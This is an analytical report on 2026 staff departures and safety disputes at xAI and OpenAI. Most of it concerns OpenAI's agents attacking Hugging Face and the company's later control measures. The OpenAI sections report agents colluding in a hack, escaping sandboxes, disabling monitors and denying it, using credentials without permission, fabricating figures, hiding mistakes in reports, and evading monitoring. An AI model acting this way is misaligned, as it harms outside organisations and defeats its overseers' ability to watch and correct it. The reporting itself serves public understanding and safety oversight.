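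Exhaustion accounts for part of the turnover. Yang wrote that he had probably caught Lyme disease long before, but noticed the symptoms only after pushing himself hard at xAI had weakened his immune system. Vahid Kazemi, a less senior employee who left in early 2026, told NBC News that he regularly worked 12-hour days, including weekends and holidays. He also complained that all the AI labs were building the same thing.

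Money may have made it easier for the co-founders to leave. The merger valued xAI at $250 billion and paid its shareholders in the stock of SpaceX, which was preparing to go public. Co-founders with large holdings could expect to sell shares soon and would not need another salary. Zhang's $100 million investment fits this explanation, although he may have had the money from elsewhere. But a coming listing can also keep people in their jobs until their remaining shares vest, so it does not explain why so many left beforehand. The plan to start Epochal is also a weak explanation, because its founders launched it eight months after leaving xAI and may have thought of it only after they left.

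On this evidence, Grok's failures probably did not cause most of the departures. If the images had never appeared, Musk would still have merged the companies, found the coding tools inadequate and reorganised the staff. The scandal may have added to the pressure on people who were already tired or in dispute with him.

The departures are also hard to call a leadership split in the full sense. Apart from the reported tension with Ba, no decision clearly divided the founders from Musk. They also had little power to stop him, because he held 85.1% of the votes in SpaceX, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, and so controlled xAI even more firmly than Zuckerberg controls Meta. Their work was still very valuable, and a letter described in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* argued that the departures and Musk's talk of rebuilding might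 require SpaceX to reconsider the value of xAI on its books.

### What a former engineer said about safety

The most direct complaint about safety has come from Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on Grok but was not a co-founder. He left in September 2025 and sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court in June 2026. He claims that xAI fired him illegally for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026) and that his attempts to put guardrails on Grok made him a target for the company's leaders (Dunya News, *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, 2026).

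Kim says he repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting safety, and feared that Grok would encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. After the Hitler posts, he worked on reassessing Grok's political bias. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented when iFeng's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026) relayed news of the lawsuit. His claims are only one side of the case, which was filed days before SpaceX was due to list its shares, when the publicity would hurt most. If his claims are true, xAI lost an internal critic about three months before the image scandal began.

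Some independent evidence supports his picture of a company that gave safety few resources. Vergnolle cites a *Washington Post* report, based on internal documents, that the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. Dan Hendrycks of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety remained an outside adviser to xAI after Ba left, but the company still needed staff to build any safeguards he suggested.

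SpaceX was more candid with investors about the risk than Musk had been with his critics. In its filing, the company warned that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have fewer safety filters, could draw scrutiny from regulators and damage its reputation.

### Three commitments

xAI signed a set of international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which included a promise to publish a safety framework. On 10 February 2025 it released a draft and said that a revised version would follow within three months. It missed that deadline, four days before the "white genocide" replies, and published the framework on 20 August. The final document concentrates on malicious use, such as help with weapons, and on humans losing control of AI. Publishing it on time would probably have done little to stop a chatbot from insulting Jews or undressing strangers.

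xAI has a better record on publishing its system prompts. In May 2025 it promised to put them on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and it published the revised prompts there after both of the July problems, which let Willison check what had changed. But publishing prompts is a limited safeguard. The July instruction came in through code elsewhere in the system, so someone reading the main prompt might not have seen it in time. Readers can also learn little from a prompt about the filters on an image generator.

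X changed its limits on Grok's images several times under pressure from governments. It first restricted image creation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers, who could still misuse the tool (RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*). By 26 January 2026, X had added guardrails against undressing real people. Reuters then found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented (*UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions*, 2026).

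In October the company, by then renamed SpaceXAI, stopped British users of the separate Grok app, which Ofcom's investigation of X could not cover, from viewing, making or sharing pornography. It also barred the app's companion chatbots, such as "Ani", from sexually explicit conversations. In the European Union, a ban on AI tools that undress people took effect around the start of December, so the law there now requires the limit that the company had already promised.

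## OpenAI, 2026: the attack on Hugging Face and the departures around it

OpenAI had been losing senior people for months when a large group of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The day before the attack began, news came out that OpenAI's head of safety was leaving. Most of the executives who left that year worked on products, sales or data centres, and the public protests over safety came mainly from more junior employees. In the autumn OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, and another member of the safety team resigned with a public warning.

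### The attack

In July, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on many AI agents at once. These are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of the agents worked together to break into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

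METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with OpenAI's agreement. Its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test would be scored.

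The report alarmed people at other companies. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention in September, left within days of reading it, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which republishes a *Wall Street Journal* article. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that California's attorney general later sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to contain experimental systems adequately, and that the company disputes this.

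OpenAI's leaders could hardly have fallen out over the attack before 20 July. They might have argued earlier about weak controls on the agents, but the departures before that date were reportedly for other reasons.

### A year of departures

Many of the entries below come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a Chinese roundup of 13 July.

| When in 2026 | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | Mission Alignment team | OpenAI closed the team |
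| April | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Moved to a new joint venture that sells to businesses |
| April | Heads of OpenAI Labs, the Sora video project and OpenAI for Science | Left as OpenAI cut back exploratory projects |
| By 10 July | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | Told staff he was leaving after a reorganisation |
| Early July | Joshua Achiam, chief futurist | Left to work on AI safety outside the leading companies |
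| Early July | Fidji Simo, chief executive of AGI deployment | Stepped down because of illness |
| 11–13 July | – | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face |
| August | Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer | Learned from Greg Brockman that her time at OpenAI was ending |
| Late August | Chris Malone, head of data centres | Left after OpenAI had divided up his job |
| About 1 October | Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, safety team | Fired |
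| By 3 October | David Robinson, safety team | Resigned with a public warning |

The number of departures depends on which roles are considered senior. 凤凰网 counted at least 11 exits between April and mid-July. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* cites a Business Insider tally of 13 senior departures in 2026 by 21 August, and Malone's exit raised it to 14. The Next Web counted seven departures or replacements since April.

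By any of these counts, people left so often that the timing of their departures alone shows little. Business Insider's tally averages about 1.7 departures a month, which gives a 97% chance of at least one in any two months even if people left at random. Brockman told *The Wall Street Journal* that every departure drew more scrutiny than it otherwise would because of the attention on OpenAI. He has an interest in playing the exits down, but he is right that some would have gone unnoticed at a less famous company.

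### Illness, sales and the stock listing

Simo's exit was the most important on the commercial side, and it seems clear that she stepped down because of her health. She has long had postural tachycardia syndrome, a circulatory disorder that causes tiredness and dizziness, and she had been missing meetings in the weeks before she left the role. Brockman, chief financial officer Sarah Friar and chief strategy officer Jason Kwon divided her duties.

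The April departures came closer to a split. Simo had joined in 2025 to turn research into revenue. She closed the app for Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and scaled back work on a browser and on hardware. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, wrote when he left that a research lab can survive in the long run only if it keeps exploring different directions. Some employees told The Information that power had moved from researchers to product managers, and perhaps from Altman to Simo. This was a real dispute, but it was about which products and research to fund, and it came three months before the attack.

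In April, Lightcap moved to run a joint venture with private equity firms, as part of an effort to catch up with Anthropic in selling to businesses. The venture, valued at $10 billion, would bring OpenAI's products to the companies those firms owned.

Dresser's removal also looks like a commercial decision. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* opens with Brockman's phone call to her in August, eight months after she took the job. The call came after the attack, so the two could be connected, but a head of sales has little say over how a company tests its agents. Simo had hired her, and after Simo left, Brockman was building his own team to compete for business customers, according to an Axios report that TechRadar cites.

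Altman and Friar, who both stayed, disagreed about the planned stock listing. According to 凤凰网, again relaying The Information, Altman wanted to list the company in the last quarter of 2026, while Friar told colleagues that OpenAI had not finished preparing. She also worried about his plan to spend $600 billion over five years. Altman then began leaving her out of some discussions about money, including one with a leading investor about servers.

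In June, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public. In late August, Friar told staff that the listing would happen in 2027 or sooner, and the company later ruled out 2026, citing safety concerns. The attack may well have contributed to the delay. But Friar had doubted the timetable before the attack because of ordinary concerns about whether the company was ready to go public, so safety probably doesn't fully explain the delay.

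### The safety executives who left before the attack

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had led safety systems since 2024. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Wired reported his exit on 10 July, one day before the attack began. The attack therefore cannot have caused his decision.

Heidecke's exit followed a decision to merge the safety and research organisations. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo to staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. The safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain took over Heidecke's post on an interim basis.

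Chen argued that the merger would involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. He may be right, since a separate team can easily see a model too late to change much. But the merger also made one executive responsible for both advancing the research and restraining it. Heidecke did not publicly object to that at the time, and he may simply have lost his position in the new structure. Chang noted that several former OpenAI employees had already moved to Anthropic.

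Achiam had been at OpenAI for almost nine years and had led the Mission Alignment team until it closed in February. In his farewell he said he wanted to keep working on AI safety outside the companies building the most advanced models, a choice similar to Miles Brundage's in 2024. Achiam cared about safety but had often criticised the wider AI safety community. 凤凰网 does not describe his farewell as a protest against his colleagues.

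### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led the safety team's work on transparency, protested in an essay for *The Atlantic* explaining his resignation. Constantin (2026) summarises the essay in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Robinson wrote that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, and that this method becomes dangerous as the models grow more capable. As evidence, he cited the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

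He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, which use several layers of protection so that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster. He called his former colleagues clever, hard-working and well-meaning, but thought the rush from one launch to the next kept them from taking enough care. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not advance faster than its ability to manage them.

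Robinson's departure has the best-documented connection of any that year to the July attack or similar failures. He named the problem himself, and he praised the people he was leaving, which makes a personal grudge less likely. But he described a general way of working that had worried him, so he might eventually have left even without the attack. He had no evident power to block a launch, and his resignation was not in itself a leadership split.

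### How OpenAI came to fire three researchers

Korbak and Balesni were well known for a 2025 paper, written before they joined OpenAI, on reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce as they work and that can reveal what they are planning. At OpenAI, both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Wang, who co-wrote the paper, was a programme manager on the safety team.

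All three had spoken up in public. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts that Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had put the chance that AI would kill everyone at more than 10%. Wang had signed a petition asking the US government to slow the development of advanced AI.

The events that led to the firings began in the summer, when Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a plan for AI companies to avoid designs that would let models do more of their reasoning out of sight. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI discussion channel that included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.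 He also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, and says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

Meanwhile, METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help interpret the records of the July attack, so Korbak was dealing with him too, through OpenAI's internal chat and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI started a leak inquiry. Its security staff called in the three researchers and some other employees, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the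 firings on 1 October.

### What each side says

The researchers deny leaking anything confidential, and Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. They also say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. Their accounts of what they heard in person differ:

- Korbak says he learned that he had lost the company's trust because of how he communicated with METR. Talking to METR, he points out, was his job.
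- Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, and that managers cited disappearing messages as a reason for dismissing him. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.
- Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work, and she says she had asked for its removal almost a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, reported it at once.

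On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to place outside safety assessors inside OpenAI, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside safety groups. They also wanted clear rules for such conversations, because colleagues had said they were now afraid to raise concerns.

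OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full. They wrote that an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They agreed with the letter about monitoring and said that contracts with outside assessors were almost ready.

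An OpenAI spokeswoman also answered two of the specific claims. She told the *Journal* that the company had not approved Signal for such use, but that the app was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the email account in itself. The company may have objected to how Wang used the access, which it has not described.

### What remains unproven

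Outsiders still don't know what information OpenAI believes the researchers mishandled, or whether any of it reached a journalist. The company says it keeps employment matters private, which is normal, and publishing the evidence could expose more secrets or lead to a lawsuit. But without the evidence, outsiders can't check the most serious accusation, the alleged breach beyond the letter.

Circumstantial evidence supports the researchers' explanation. OpenAI fired three prominent internal critics at the same time, while they were pressing for more openness and the company was deciding how much outsiders should see. The company's record, including the exit agreements exposed in 2024, also counts against it. thezvi recalls the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who says the company used a pretext to fire him after he took security concerns to the board.

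None of this proves the reason was a pretext. People who work closely with outside auditors have more opportunities than most to break confidentiality rules, so a genuine leak inquiry would probably have included Korbak and Balesni too. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security precaution throughout Silicon Valley. That may be true, but an employer investigating a leak will still find such messages suspicious.

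The most useful evidence for judging between the two accounts would be a comparison with the other employees whom investigators questioned, but none is public. If some of them had also used Signal with Greenblatt but had never criticised the company, and they kept their jobs, the researchers' account would be much more convincing. OpenAI's account would be much more convincing if it disciplined everyone who broke the same rules.

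The July attack probably contributed to Korbak's dismissal, since it gave him the job of dealing with METR and brought Greenblatt into that work. Its link to the other two cases is weaker. Balesni was in touch with Greenblatt about the monitoring proposal, and Wang's case concerned an email account. The leak inquiry was about Astra's design.

The three researchers were staff, so the firings alone are not a leadership split. But the firings do show that the executives were prepared to lose respected safety researchers at a bad moment and to defend the decision together. No OpenAI executive is known to have objected in public, and the board member and senior executive who had discussed Balesni's proposal with him have not come forward. Ilya Sutskever argued for the Superalignment team until late 2023, but the three researchers seem never to have had a supporter of that rank.

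### Brockman's political donations

The longest-running conflict between a leader and safety-minded staff was over Brockman's political spending. In August 2025, he and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were the main backers of the launch of Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections. Fortune (2025) described it as a $100 million network that aimed to support AI-friendly politicians and block cumbersome regulation.

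Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2025. The group said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026, and told *The New York Times* in February that it expected the money in the first quarter. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the money never arrived.

Employees saw the donation as OpenAI's leaders trying to prevent regulation. Some also disliked the methods of groups connected to the super PAC. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes a paid campaign to have social media influencers warn about Chinese AI, and two X accounts that pretended to take opposite sides in the debate about AI. One posted a picture of a rifle in response to a warning about the technology. Reporters traced both accounts to Build American AI, the super PAC's sister organisation, which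 blamed an outside contractor.

In May, employees confronted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, at a tense meeting, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, Kwon showed staff a statement in advance, according to internal messages that Lovely (2026) reported on for Semafor in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) the same day. The company wrote that it had never given money to a super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that no outside political group spoke for it.

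The statement pleased some staff, but it did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future. Nathan Leamer, who ran Build American AI, had told Transformer on 3 May that OpenAI was one of his four funders, and later said that the corporate funders "all have a say." OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company ever provided money. Leamer may have been counting Brockman's personal donation as OpenAI's, the same confusion that had upset the employees.

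Ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff in an internal message that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become for them, and that he had no plans to give more.

According to Lovely's headline, the employees forced Brockman to back down. Brockman's message supports that, because he linked the decision to the effect on people at OpenAI. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, also credited pressure from inside and outside the company, though it benefits from saying so. But the second payment was already overdue at the end of March, well before the May meeting, so Brockman may have been hesitating for other reasons. He had also said in May that he did not agree with all of the group's spending.

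The dispute continued after Brockman stopped giving. Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026) reports that in July seven OpenAI employees donated more than $215,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who want stricter safety rules. Leading the Future still had the Brockmans' first $25 million. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that by October the group was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races while Brockman was calling for federal safety rules. His defence, from 2025, is that a person can support AI without opposing regulation.

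This conflict began before the attack, since Brockman had stopped the donations a month earlier. The attack probably made it harder to settle, because the case for regulation became more urgent while his money was still helping candidates who opposed strict rules.

### Where the leaders stood

In a November headline, The Information predicted that Brockman's push into cybersecurity would lead to a showdown over safety. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday*, expected him to announce on 3 September that OpenAI would widen access to its tools. According to BuzzArena's *OpenAI développe des IA qui exploitent des failles*, on 12 November he presented two products that use AI agents to find and fix software flaws, and told companies that their protection would be only as good as the AI model they used. One of the products relies on a version of Astra that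 OpenAI trained to find flaws and check whether an attacker could exploit them.

This could divide the leaders, because the skills that help a customer find its weaknesses are close to those OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face, and any delay for safety also delays sales. But a forecast of conflict is weak evidence that the conflict has begun. Brockman has also put resources into security. He said OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August because of the attack.

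Altman was more cautious in public about advanced AI research than he was about the stock listing. In September he agreed with Dario Amodei of Anthropic that the industry should pace its most advanced research. Later in the year he and Brockman appeared together at a conference in New York, where Altman called for more caution and warned about companies racing one another without knowing what their rivals were doing. Nothing in TheWrap's report of their remarks suggests a quarrel between them.

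Pachocki shared some of the fired researchers' worries. He called The Information's September article about Astra confused, but in the same post he raised concerns about an industry-wide race towards AI that people cannot monitor.

During the Hugging Face inquiry, Glaese wanted to make sure that outside groups could not see OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak thought METR would get too little access. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited investigation. Glaese's concern was reasonable because the designs of OpenAI's models are valuable. Even Anthropic withheld its model designs when it gave METR's staff almost as much access as its own employees have. But Glaese was responsible for both research and safety, and protecting the company's secrets conflicted with letting outsiders check its work.

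Chen had designed the structure that gave Glaese both jobs. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that Chen also ran research, while Brockman ran the applied organisation, which builds products. In 2026 the sharpest disagreements over safety were between the executives and their staff. The leaders did not divide neatly between research and products, though such a split could develop. The research leaders defended the firings, and Brockman moved engineers to security.

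## OpenAI, 2026: which promises changed after the attack

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI changed much of what it had told the public about controlling its models. It tightened its rules for training, began to report its agents' misbehaviour regularly and held back a model it had planned to release. But the contracts it signed with outside evaluators gave them much less access than Altman had pledged. The new safety framework the company had promised does not appear to have come out by late November. The limits on development that Jakub Pachocki proposed that month require rivals to agree.

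### Two pauses in training

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested smaller ones, and restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. It had also stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and then checked each project before letting it resume.

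The attack was one reason for the changes. Another was OpenAI's conclusion on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might be "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest risk level in its safety framework. Mia Glaese told reporters that everything the company was doing was "intended to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again" (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*). OpenAI described the changes as part of a wider tightening.

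OpenAI also set new rules for monitoring its models as they run. Automated classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Help Net Security reports that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. This cost arises whenever a monitored model runs, whereas OpenAI's managers could refuse the Superalignment team's requests for computing power one at a time.

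In August, the rules covered training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the monitoring to every internal deployment that uses tools.

The second pause came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. It resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which puts the start at 20 September.

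During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. Some escaped their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them), moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses and found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

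OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It bases this rule on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, so it could relax the rule later. The rule is still a stronger and more specific commitment than a general promise to contain models, and OpenAI accepted delays to its research for it. Outsiders have had little chance to check the result. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened.

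### The model OpenAI held back

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its strongest model. According to Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Altman gave no details when Politico asked him about the decision. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (2026), he did say that the company tests alignment and wants every model to follow its user's wishes more dependably than the one before. OpenAI did release the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol.

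OpenAI replaced the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* focuses on better spreadsheets, scientific work and lower prices. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes passages from the system card, the document in which OpenAI describes a model's risks. According to those passages, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault.

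GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on the shelved model, since the quoted passages compare it only with GPT-6. But Altman's standard was that each model should be more reliable than the last, and a similar score doesn't clearly meet that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to outsiders that reaches its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

OpenAI gave up nearly two months of sales of a better model during a close race with Anthropic for business customers, which is good evidence of restraint in one case. But the company hasn't yet made a commitment that outsiders can check, because it hasn't said how badly a model must do on these tests before it cancels a release.

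### A framework still in progress

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to capability thresholds in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. On 18 August the company said it was rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds. It wanted closer monitoring throughout development, earlier work on alignment and security, and tougher safeguards as it scaled up the later stages of training, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*.

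On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still writing the rules for them.

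OpenAI's September text described what ought to happen. By 18 November the company went further, saying that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. But it also wrote that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear whether anyone outside the teams building a model has to approve them.

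Responsibility for this work is also in dispute. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists. The team assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI broke up the group most familiar with the old framework shortly before deciding to replace that framework.

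The framework seems to be getting stricter, but readers will need the full new text to know whether OpenAI has also dropped any old requirements. Meanwhile, OpenAI still uses the High and Critical thresholds, including for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Reporting what the agents do

Until September, OpenAI had no regular way of telling the public when its agents misbehaved. It admitted that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal," and outsiders sometimes reported incidents before the company did. In early September, researchers and journalists revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and used it as a message board. The company responded by promising a disclosure framework.

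OpenAI had published the framework, along with six incidents, by 17 September. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes them. On 27 occasions during training, an unreleased version of Astra left notes telling itself not to be subservient to humans. GPT-5.6 Sol left itself notes about hiding mistakes, including "Be transparent only if asked." One model used exposed credentials without permission while looking for earnings figures, then made the figures up when it couldn't find them. Other agents passed messages through an internal software store, and some uploaded files to public websites after OpenAI had told them to use only local ones.

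In October OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents disabled monitoring or alerts, both within a week of the company resuming use of its strongest models. On 3 October an agent working on an internal coding job switched off alerts meant for OpenAI's security team. It had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app and interpreted that instruction too broadly. Three days later another agent removed its own monitor while copying code and then denied it, NDTV reported. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, and that it had also found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring off.

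These reports show that OpenAI discloses incidents that make its new safeguards look incomplete, so the commitment has become stronger in practice as well as on paper. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which incidents to include. Altman said in October that more disclosures were coming, none as serious as those already public. He also said that the company gives affected organisations time to fix security flaws before disclosing them. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's lawsuit cites 80 incidents, though the two totals may count different things.

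### What evaluators could see before the pledge

In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) called independent assessments critical to safety, but this was too vague to count as a commitment. In practice, OpenAI kept a good deal of control. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without the usual safeguards. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published, as METR (2026) disclosed.

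A pilot with METR and Redwood Research went much further. It ran from 21 July, the day after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, to 11 August. One researcher from each group could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on its premises and gave them computers they could not take away, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

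With this access, the two researchers quickly found a method that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security limits and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the patches.

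OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive passages, and the evaluators could not disclose on their own what it had removed.

### From Altman's pledge to four contracts

On 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Mikita Balesni, one of the three fired safety researchers, wrote that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week. Given Altman's promise, he had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

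Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said it was still committed to outside evaluators, and on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. The blogger thezvi quotes most of the terms below from OpenAI and the evaluators.

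| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six researchers for four months, testing four agreed claims |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Narrower than METR proposed; a second study still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
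| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, including an analysis of internal incidents like the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was "less expansive." OpenAI plans a longer study with Transluce in early 2027, with more access to models and to information about how test results affect releases.

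Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a finding, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish information learned in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal.

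The access terms are stricter. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it may suggest others, and OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Evaluators do not get access to Slack, where staff talk informally. They must involve OpenAI's management to have a substantive conversation with anyone not on the approved list, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which appears to retell a report by NPR.

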